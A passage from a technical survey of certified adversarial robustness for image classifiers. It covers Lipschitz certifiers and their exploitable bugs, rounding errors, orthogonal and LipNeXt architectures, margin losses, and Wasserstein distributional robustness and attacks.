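Both are close after two rounds, but only the right-hand column is safe to use in a certificate.

A small underestimate may do no harm in practice, since the product of layer constants is usually too high. Coding mistakes are more dangerous. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

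The worst involved power iteration. After each round, the code divided v by its length to rescale it to length 1 and avoid overflow. It added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. The added constant is harmless for ordinary vectors, but when a layer's weights are so small that WᵀWv is much shorter than 10⁻⁹, the division no longer restores it to length 1, and the estimated norm shrinks towards zero.

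Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary MNIST network that had 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's behaviour and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same, but the computed constant fell sharply. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, they found adversarial examples within that radius. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who ran the certifier would get the same certified score.

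A second mistake was in the comparison of scores, where the code was meant to exclude only the top class but excluded every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores were equal, no classes were left to compare, and the input passed at any radius, although a tie means that it lies on the decision boundary. An attacker with access to the network could search for such inputs, and the team found them for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Third, with weights around 10⁻³⁸, rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant exactly zero, so the code certified every input.

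To fix this, they wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepts the program only if it can prove that the code meets a written specification, which here requires every certified prediction to be stable. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and when it rounds a number to save time, it adds the largest possible rounding error to its bound.

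This rigour barely changed how many images the program could certify. On a network trained for certification, it certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older code. The close match suggests that the older code's estimates were about right for networks that nobody had tampered with. Computing the bounds was slow, taking 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but each prediction afterwards took only about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only plain ReLU networks without biases.

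### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes the network computes with exact real numbers, but networks in practice round after every operation. Rounding breaks the Lipschitz argument, because two inputs can be as close as the number format allows and still have scores that differ by a fixed rounding step. No finite L therefore holds for the network that actually runs.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters. He found false certificates for three networks that the verified certifier had been used on, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. He also searched around every certified test image at the usual radii and found no false certificates.

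That changed when Murray tampered with the MNIST network, adding a million to the output of every unit in its last hidden layer and correcting for it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

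The solution is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and add an allowance for rounding. The lead over each rival j, as the computer calculates it, must satisfy

$$\hat m_j(x) \;>\; L_j\,\varepsilon + E_j^{\text{input}} + E_j^{\text{ball}}$$

The first allowance, E_j^input, bounds the rounding error in the lead at the original input x. The second bounds it at every input within ε of x. The proof needs both because it uses the computed lead at x to bound the exact lead there, applies the Lipschitz bound to get a bound on the exact lead at the changed input, and then converts that into a bound on the computed lead. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, another proof checker, but the Python program that applies it is not verified. The program rejected every false certificate he had found. It also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds the rounding error to the bound, which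 cut the computation time for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 20 seconds.

The allowance has to cover the worst rounding that could occur, and on some networks that is expensive. These are the shares of test images that the method certified, whether or not the network had classified them correctly:

| Dataset and radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With measurements in 64-bit |
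|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The last column comes from also running the network at higher precision before it is deployed, which gives tighter limits on the rounding error. CIFAR-10 loses the most because the allowance grows with the norm of the input, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. The norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times the radius. For handwritten characters, the ratio is only 35, and a network of the same design lost 1.16 percentage points. At 16-bit precision, the allowance is so large that the method certifies nothing on any of the networks.

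## Training networks for large certified margins

The certified radius is the score margin divided by √2·L, so a useful certificate needs a large margin and a small, known L. Ordinary training does not keep L small. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) computed a bound on L of about 12 million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With that bound, certifying the benchmark radius of 0.141 would take a score margin of well over a million. Training has to raise the margins as well as control L, because a network that gives every class nearly the same score can have L = 1 and still have certified radii close to zero.

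### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues did both with one change to the loss. The user picks a radius c, and the program adds √2·c·L to the score of every class except the correct one before computing the loss:

$$z_j' = z_j + \sqrt{2}\,c\,L \;\; (j \ne y), \qquad z_y' = z_y$$

The correct class still has the highest score only if its margin was more than √2·c·L, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius above c.

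Suppose a picture has scores of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog, and c = 0.5. If L = 1, the offset is 0.71 and the loss rises from 0.35 to 0.61. If L = 10, the offset is 7.1 and the loss rises to 6.2. Training can lower this loss by increasing the cat score's lead over the other scores or by reducing L.

The method needs a value for L at every training step, and running power iteration to convergence each time would be slow. Because the weights change little between steps, Tsuzuku and colleagues kept the vector from the previous step and ran one more round. This adds about as much work as one more image in the batch. They also included batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal values, in the calculation of L. Earlier methods limited the weights but ignored this layer, which could undo the limit by scaling the values back up.

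The largest test used a 16-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The network reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary network, and its median certified radius was just over 0.029. Under an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5 it kept 55.1% accuracy, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary network, so it was much more robust than its certificates could prove. With c = 0.1 and a slightly altered design, the median radius rose above 0.08, enough to cover a one-step change in about 400 of an image's 3,072 brightness values, but accuracy fell to 86%.

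A tighter bound on L gives larger certificates. Fazlyab and colleagues tightened the bound by using the fact that a ReLU never decreases when its input increases, which the layer-by-layer product ignores. For example, the function x − ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but adding the constants of its two parts gives 2. Their method rewrites ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2, so the function becomes x/2 − |x|/2. Each term has a constant of ½, and the bound is ½ + ½ = 1. They trained networks to increase the certified radius computed from bounds of this kind. Most later work instead builds networks for which the layer-by-layer product is accurate.

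### Layers that preserve length

A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is 1. A chain of orthogonal layers also preserves length, so the product of the layers' norms is exactly the chain's Lipschitz constant L.

ReLU is poorly suited to Lipschitz networks because it can erase the distance between inputs. For example, it maps both −1 and −2 to 0. Many of these networks instead use MinMax, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger and then the smaller. Since MinMax only reorders the values, it preserves the length of the vector.

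The simplest way to get nearly orthogonal weights is to add a penalty to the training loss, as Parseval networks did in 2017:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. If W is a single number w, a gradient step on the penalty, with suitable settings, replaces w by w(1 + ½(1 − w²)). Starting from 0.5, repeated steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. But during real training, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and Brau and colleagues note that there is only time for a few corrective steps per update. The weights end up close to orthogonal, and the small errors multiply across layers. If each of 20 layers has a norm of 1.05, the product is 2.65, and every certified radius is 2.65 times smaller than at L = 1.

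Reparameterisation removes this error by never training W directly. The program trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top), \qquad \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}A^3 + \dots$$

The matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Therefore WᵀW = exp(−A)exp(A) = I, whatever θ is. For example,

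$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.7 & -1.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.88 & -0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.88 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a rotation by 0.5 radians. Gradient descent can change the four numbers in θ freely, and W is always a rotation.

The difficulty is the infinite sum. Stopping after the A² term in this example gives a matrix that lengthens every vector by 0.8%, so L is no longer 1. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a formula that needs no such approximation:

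$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W turns (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, −x₁). V can have far fewer columns than W, which saves computation.

Convolutions, the usual layers for images, are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution computes each output from a small patch of the image, using the same weights everywhere, and arranging those weights into an orthogonal matrix does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, which splits the image into spatial frequencies. At each frequency the convolution is a matrix multiplication, so they can use their formula there and then transform back.

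### LipNeXt

Training reparameterised layers requires repeatedly evaluating their formula and differentiating through it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by starting with orthogonal weights and using an update that keeps them orthogonal. They scaled the network to two billion parameters.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step, X − ηG, generally produces a matrix that is not orthogonal. LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates X. Leaving aside a constant factor and the averaging of gradients over steps, the update is

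$$A = -\frac{\eta}{2}\,(X^\top G - G^\top X), \qquad X_{\text{new}} = X \exp(A)$$

Because A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal. Suppose X = I, η = 0.1 and G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The ordinary step would shrink the vector (1, 0) to length 0.9, while the LipNeXt step rotates it by 0.1 radians and keeps its length at 1.

The update still contains the exponential of a matrix A, but large networks train with small step sizes, so A now has a very small norm and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops after the A² term if the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, after A³ if it is below 0.25 and after A⁴ if it is below 1. Otherwise, it computes the full exponential.

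The leftover errors are tiny but can add up. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, stopping after the A² term stretches vectors by one part in ten million, and 100,000 such updates would stretch them by about 1%. LipNeXt therefore replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

Hu and colleagues also adapted Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to an earlier version. LipNeXt adds up the recent updates A, halves the sum and applies it to the earlier weights. It doesn't average the weight matrices directly because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of a quarter turn left and a quarter turn right is the zero matrix. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either the regular correction or Lookahead lowered certified accuracy by just under one percentage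 point.

An orthogonal matrix can mix the channels (the separate values that a network stores at each position in the image), but the network must also combine information from different positions. Ordinary convolutions do this with weighted sums of neighbouring values, which change lengths. A kernel that adds 0.6 of one pixel to 0.8 of the next preserves the length of an image with a single bright pixel, but it multiplies a uniform image by 1.4. Hu and colleagues give a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. It then merely shifts the image, perhaps with its sign reversed. (The theorem needs a kernel that is small compared with the image, as kernels normally are. On a strip of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve every distance.)

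LipNeXt therefore uses shifts in place of convolutions. Each block does the following:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels one step up, one sixteenth down, one sixteenth left and one sixteenth right, with values that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite one.
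4. Undo the mixing with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

Mixing before the shift lets each block move a different combination of channels. Without any shifts, accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

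In exact arithmetic, none of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. But LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that whether L = 1 holds then depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the certifier.

### Why standard attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, combine information from different positions through attention. Each position holds a vector, called a token, which the attention layer replaces with a weighted average of all the tokens. The layer computes the weights from products of tokens with each other, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

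Two tokens, s and a, are enough to show it. Let each be a single number and set all the layer's learned weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,a, \qquad w = \frac{e^{sa}}{e^{s^2} + e^{sa}}$$

At s = 0, the slope of this output with respect to s is ½ + a²/4, which is unbounded over all inputs. It is 25.5 when a = 10 and about 2,500 when a = 100. The a² term appears because changing s changes the weight on a at a rate proportional to a, and the output multiplies that weight by a again.

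Limiting the size of the tokens would make the Lipschitz constant of self-attention finite, though possibly very large. Researchers have also replaced the dot products in self-attention with bounded measures of similarity. Even so, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Sharing out a limited margin

With L fixed at 1, training can only improve the margins, and they cannot all be large. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because otherwise some point between them would be certified as both classes. Lai and colleagues found that no training image in their experiment had a score margin above 2.0, even when they rewarded large margins more heavily.

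They also offer the theoretical explanation that a small L limits how well a network can fit its training data, which puts a lower bound on the average margin loss. This bound depends on the norm of the images. For CIFAR-10, where the norm is about 28, the bound is negative, so the measured margins are better evidence.

Brau and colleagues accordingly describe the loss functions as policies for spending a fixed budget of margin. The hinge loss can serve as one, with a target margin of √2·L·ε in place of 1:

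$$[\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M]_+$$

Every image below the target gets the same push, including hopeless cases, and images that reach it get none.

Cross-entropy with an offset m and a temperature t is a smoother version. The program subtracts m from the correct score, which has the same effect as adding m to all the others, and divides all the scores by t. With two classes the loss is

$$t \log\!\big(1 + e^{(m-M)/t}\big)$$

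Setting m = √2·L·ε targets a certified radius of ε. At a temperature near zero, the loss is almost the hinge loss. A higher temperature keeps rewarding margin beyond the target, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

The temperature matters because 1-Lipschitz networks have small margins. With two classes and a temperature of 1, the margin of 0.2 that certifies the benchmark radius corresponds to a probability of only 55%. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* that a fixed temperature leaves images too close to the boundary, and that pushing L too low makes the boundary too smooth to separate the classes. They set the temperature in proportion to L·ε. L can then be larger than 1, as long as the margins grow with it. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents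 of points, a network trained with their loss classified and certified every point at the correct target radius. When the target was too large, the method of Leino and colleagues produced a nearly straight boundary that cut through both crescents.

That method, GloRo, adds an extra class, written ⊥, which means "not certified". Its score is the highest score that any rival of the top class could reach if the attacker used all of ε to close the gap:

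$$z_\perp = \max_{j \ne \text{top}} z_j + \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

For the picture with scores 3, 2 and 0 and L = 1, z_⊥ is 2.71 at ε = 0.5, so "cat" still has the highest score and the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, z_⊥ rises to 3.41 and the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, with ⊥ as an answer that is never correct. For two classes and a correct prediction, this loss is cross-entropy with a temperature of 1 and an offset of log(1 + e^m), so GloRo distributes margin in much the same way as cross-entropy with a temperature and offset. On CIFAR-10, GloRo training reduced the bound on the Lipschitz constant from 12 million to 15.8. The true constant was at least 11.0, so little of the bound was slack.

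Logit annealing, the loss that Lai and colleagues introduced, spends less on images that already have a comfortable margin. It multiplies the offset cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class rises:

$$-T\,(1-p)^{\beta} \log p$$

Here p already includes the offset ξ and the temperature T, and the usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The table shows how fast each loss falls as the margin grows, for two classes, L = 1 and an offset or target of 2:

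| Score margin | Certified radius | Hinge | Cross-entropy with offset, t = 0.75 | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Logit annealing pushes hardest on images near the decision boundary and hardly at all on those with a margin of 2, where offset cross-entropy still pushes at half strength. On CIFAR-100, logit annealing gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for plain cross-entropy. Adding a reward for margin that never tapers off gave 0.275 and spread the radii more unevenly. In a small CIFAR-10 network, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing modestly raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, from 62.1% to 63.4%, and lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 77.5% to 76.9%.

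### What a larger offset costs

Three images on a line are enough to show why aiming for a larger radius can cost accuracy. Two cats are at −1 and 1, and a dog is at 0. Suppose the lead of "cat" over "dog" can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so that the size of the lead is the certified radius. These are the leads that minimise the total hinge loss for three targets:

| Target radius | Lead at both cats | Lead at the dog | Correct | Certified at 0.4 | Certified at 1 |
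|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

For a target of 0.4, any lead between 0.4 and 0.6 at the cats gives zero loss. Raising the target to 0.8 reduces the dog's margin and increases the cats'. At 1.5, the loss is lowest when the network misclassifies the dog, because correcting the error would raise the loss on the two cats by more than it would lower the loss on the dog. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if the target is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives the same scores to every input.

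The same trade-off between radius and accuracy appears in a much larger network. Hu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter LipNeXt on ImageNet for two radii, with training targets of up to 1.5 times each radius. The network trained for a radius of 36/255 classified 55.9% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 40.2% for the one trained for a radius of 1, which is about seven times as large.

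## Wasserstein balls and attacks on a whole distribution

A certified radius applies to one input at a time, so a guarantee about shifting data needs a distance between whole distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into another.

Suppose that P has half its mass at 0 on a line and half at 4, while Q has half at 1 and half at 4. A coupling is a plan that lists how much mass goes from each point of P to each point of Q:

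| | To 1 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 | a | 0.5 − a |
| From 4 | 0.5 − a | a |

For any a between 0 and 0.5, the rows add up to the masses of P and the columns to those of Q. If moving mass costs its distance, the average cost is

$$a \cdot 1 + (0.5-a)\cdot 4 + (0.5-a)\cdot 3 + a \cdot 0 = 3.5 - 6a$$

The cheapest plan has a = 0.5. It moves the mass at 0 to 1, leaves the rest alone and costs 0.5.

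In general, with Π(P, Q) for the set of all couplings and d for the distance between two points,

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

A larger p penalizes long moves more heavily. At p = ∞ a maximum replaces the average, and W∞ is the longest distance any mass travels under the plan that minimizes this distance. In the example, W₁ is 0.5, W₂ is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and W∞ is 1. In general W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W∞, so at the same radius ε the W₁ ball contains the W₂ ball, which contains the W∞ ball. A radius therefore means little unless p is known. Sinha and colleagues leave out the root and measure the budget ρ in transport cost, so a W₂ ball of radius 0.05 has ρ = 0.05² = 0.0025.

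### Labels and unseen inputs

In classification, each data point is a pair of an input x and a label y. An attacker who could swap labels cheaply would make any classifier look bad. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, therefore use a distance that makes this impossible, as do Sinha and colleagues:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \begin{cases} \|x-x'\| & \text{if } y = y' \\ \infty & \text{if } y \ne y' \end{cases}$$

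A transport plan with finite cost never moves mass from one label to another, so if 10% of the original images have the label "cat", 10% of the images under every distribution in the ball also have that label. Assigning infinite cost to changes outside one region of an image can likewise confine an attacker to that region.

Wasserstein balls contain inputs that are absent from the data. Balls built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of difference between distributions, do not. For a finite data set P, the divergence is

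$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_z Q(z)\log\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}$$

KL(Q‖P) divides by P(z), so it is infinite if Q puts any mass where P has none. Moving the half of the mass at 0 by 0.001 makes it infinite, although W₁ is only 0.0005. A KL ball around a set of photographs therefore contains only reweighted versions of the set. An attacker limited to this ball could double the weight of the hardest photographs but could not change any pixels. A KL ball suits some problems, such as when a rare kind of patient becomes more common, but it excludes adversarial examples.

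### One budget for each input, or one for all

A pointwise attacker, the kind in ordinary adversarial training, may move every input by up to ε. A distributional attacker may choose any distribution in the Wasserstein ball, so the highest average loss it can cause is

$$\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(x,y)\big]$$

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that the pointwise attacker's average loss is never larger than the distributional attacker's, and that the two are equal at p = ∞. The pointwise attacker's best changes to all the inputs together turn P into a new distribution. No mass has moved further than ε, so this distribution lies in the ball, and the distributional attacker can choose it too. At p = ∞ the distributional attacker can do no better, because no mass may move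 further than ε, and splitting an input's mass between several places cannot beat putting all of it in the worst one. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore training against a W∞ ball.

For finite p, the attacker can save on some inputs and spend on others. With n inputs of equal weight, and x̃ᵢ for the changed version of xᵢ, the constraint is essentially

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\tilde x_i, x_i)^p \;\le\; \varepsilon^p$$

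Suppose that every input lies exactly 0.5 from the decision boundary, and count a tie on the boundary as an error. A pointwise attacker with ε = 0.05 causes no errors. A W₁ attacker with the same radius can leave 90% of the inputs alone and move the other 10% by 0.5 each, for an average of 0.05. In general, the share of the mass that can reach the boundary is (0.05/0.5)^p:

| Ball of radius 0.05 | Largest share of errors |
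|---|---|
| W₁ | 10% |
| W₂ | 1% |
| W₃ | 0.1% |
| W∞ | 0 |

With 15 inputs, 10% of the mass equals one and a half inputs, so the W₁ attacker moves one input whole and splits another, sending half of its mass to the boundary. The constraint on x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ doesn't allow splitting. Staib and Jegelka cite a result that, for a Lipschitz loss, the attacker never needs to split more than one input, so ignoring splits changes the average loss by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Splitting can matter more when the aim is to count errors, so Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, search for misclassified points near each input and then decide how much of that input's mass to send there.

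Staib and Jegelka also trained networks against a shared budget. Their program stores a separate limit for each training image, starting at ε. For each batch, it pools the limits, searches for the changes that raise the batch's loss most within the pooled budget, and stores the resulting limits for the next time it uses those images. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the individual limits varied widely for W₂ and gathered around 0.1 as p rose to 7, as the theory predicts.

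Under a multi-step pointwise attack, the network with the lowest error came from ordinary adversarial training with several attack steps, not from training against the stronger, pooled attacker. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their search may have missed the worst distribution, or that training traded some pointwise robustness for resistance to the pooled attacker. The second explanation is compatible with their theorem, which compares two attackers on one fixed network and doesn't imply that either training method gives a better network.

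### What a shared budget could stand for

The most literal reading of a Wasserstein ball is an attacker who chooses how much to change each image and only has to keep the average change within a limit. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) describes such an adversary. Real attackers concentrate on inputs that are worth attacking or whose classification is easy to flip. An average limit would fit an attacker who pays for each unit of change, or who faces a monitor that checks only the average change over a batch.

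Most attackers face no such limit. The bound on a change is usually meant to keep a person from noticing it, and people look at one picture at a time. An average limit permits some very visible changes. A CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, which is its distance from a completely black image, so a W₁ attacker with a radius of 0.05 can black out one image in 560. The label stays the same, so the attack succeeds whenever the network doesn't give the black image its original label. A W₂ attacker with the same radius can black out only about one image in 314,000, which makes W₂ a more reasonable, though still odd, model of a stealthy attacker.

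The ball can also represent the conditions a classifier may meet in use, with no attacker involved. Kumar and colleagues point out that lighting and weather change some images more than others, so a single limit for every image describes these changes poorly. Bai and colleagues connect the ball to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the assumed probabilities are right. The finite training set is one source of this uncertainty. Staib and Jegelka note that if the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training data, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the data covers every attack of size ε₂ on the true distribution.

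This reading is only as good as the distance it uses, and ℓ2 distance between pixels is a poor fit. Dimming every CIFAR-10 image by 10% shifts the distribution by about 2.8, more than fifty times the radius of 0.05, though the change would hardly bother people. The problem is worse for sampling error. For ε₁ to be small, nearly every new photograph would have to lie very close to some training photograph with the same label, but photographs of different cats are not that close to each other. The ball also excludes any change in class frequencies, which is one of the most common kinds of shift.

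A distance made for the expected shift works better. Kumar and colleagues measure how strongly an image's colour balance has changed, rather than how far its pixels have moved. Their classifier applies a random colour shift to each image, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, before predicting. For two images at distance d, the randomly shifted versions overlap so much that the chance of a correct answer differs by at most

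$$\psi(d) = \operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\Big)$$

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. Because ψ flattens out as d grows, its average over many unequal shifts is at most its value at the average shift. Accuracy anywhere in a W₁ ball of radius ε therefore falls by at most ψ(ε), which is about 4 percentage points when ε is a tenth of σ. The proof uses only the average shift, so here the shared budget is the natural thing to bound. The bound still assumes the worst shift in the ball, and real weather is not trying to fool anyone.

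Finally, one can treat the shared budget as a mathematical convenience. Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed limit with a penalty γ per unit of transport cost. They show that the problem then separates into one maximisation per input, and that each is easy to solve if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. Wasserstein adversarial training depends on this. The method is useful even if no real attacker pools a budget, because a bound on that attacker's average loss also holds for the pointwise attacker with the same ε.

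The bound is convenient but pessimistic. In the example with every input 0.5 from the boundary, the W₁ ball allows 10% errors, while the pointwise attacker causes none. Still, this reading seems the most defensible of the three for small changes measured in pixels, because it requires only a valid bound, not a realistic attacker. For natural shifts, the second reading is better if the distance fits the shift.

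### The same name for a distance between two images

Some papers on "Wasserstein attacks" treat a single image, rather than the whole dataset, as the distribution, with brightness as the mass and pixels as its locations. Each image again has its own budget, so these are pointwise attacks with an unusual measure of distance.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed measuring adversarial perturbations by Wasserstein distance because ℓp norms ignore where pixels are. Take a strip of ten pixels, all black except the first, which has brightness 1. Moving the bright dot one place along gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the largest possible, and a Wasserstein distance of 1. Moving 0.3 of the brightness to the far end gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 0.3 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Small shifts, rotations and distortions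 therefore produce small Wasserstein distances, while faint noise all over the image can produce a large one.

The attack is PGD with a projection onto the Wasserstein ball. An exact projection took too long to compute, so the attack uses an approximate one and moves brightness only within a 5 × 5 neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.1, enough to move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, it reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%.

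That defence did not last, because the attack was weaker than it looked. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) found that the approximate projection placed images well inside the ball instead of on its edge, leaving much of the allowed perturbation unused. At a radius of 0.005, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 65.6% accuracy under the old attack, even after tuning the attack, but only 3.4% under an attack with an exact projection.

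Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a flaw in the definition as well. The definition rescaled every image to a total brightness of 1 before comparing, so a uniformly dimmed image was at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the original. Dividing all the brightness values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images. Their corrected ball keeps the total brightness fixed and every pixel within its valid range. They also built a stronger attack. At one radius, it reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 82% under the original attack.

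Even training against the stronger attack did little to make networks resist the natural changes that had motivated the new distance. On MNIST, the trained network did worse than an ordinary one under most of the shifts, rotations and blurs, though on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a mild blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%.

Certifying robustness under this threat model needed a new approach. Many existing methods compute the range of values each pixel can take and propagate those ranges through the network. Wong and colleagues pointed out that even a small Wasserstein ball lets an attacker move all of any one pixel's intensity to its neighbours, or fill the pixel from them, so the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

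*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) got around this by describing an image by the flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels that turn a fixed reference image into it. For example, turning the strip (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) takes a flow of 0.2 from the first pixel to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third. These add up to 0.3, which is the Wasserstein distance between the strips. In two dimensions, many different flows give the same image, but the smallest total still equals the W₁ distance if brightness travels only along rows and columns. A certificate for the sum of absolute changes in the flows is therefore also a Wasserstein certificate.

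They obtained one by randomised smoothing, with noise from a Laplace distribution added to the flows instead of the pixels. If the winning class has a share p_A of the vote, no attack can change the result within a radius of

$$\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}$$

where distance between pixels is now measured in a straight line. For σ = 0.01 and a 99% vote, the radius is 0.011. Noise in the flows also does less damage to the image. The total brightness of a k × k patch changes only through flows across its edge, so its variance is 4kσ², compared with k²σ² when every pixel gets its own noise. For a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, that halves the variance.

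The certified radii are nevertheless tiny. The best medians were 0.013 on MNIST and 0.0002 on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to moving one five-thousandth of the image's brightness by one pixel. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) shows how to replace the random vote with a deterministic proof. Turning flows into an image is a linear operation plus a constant, so the method merges it into the network's first layer and runs an existing certifier on the result.

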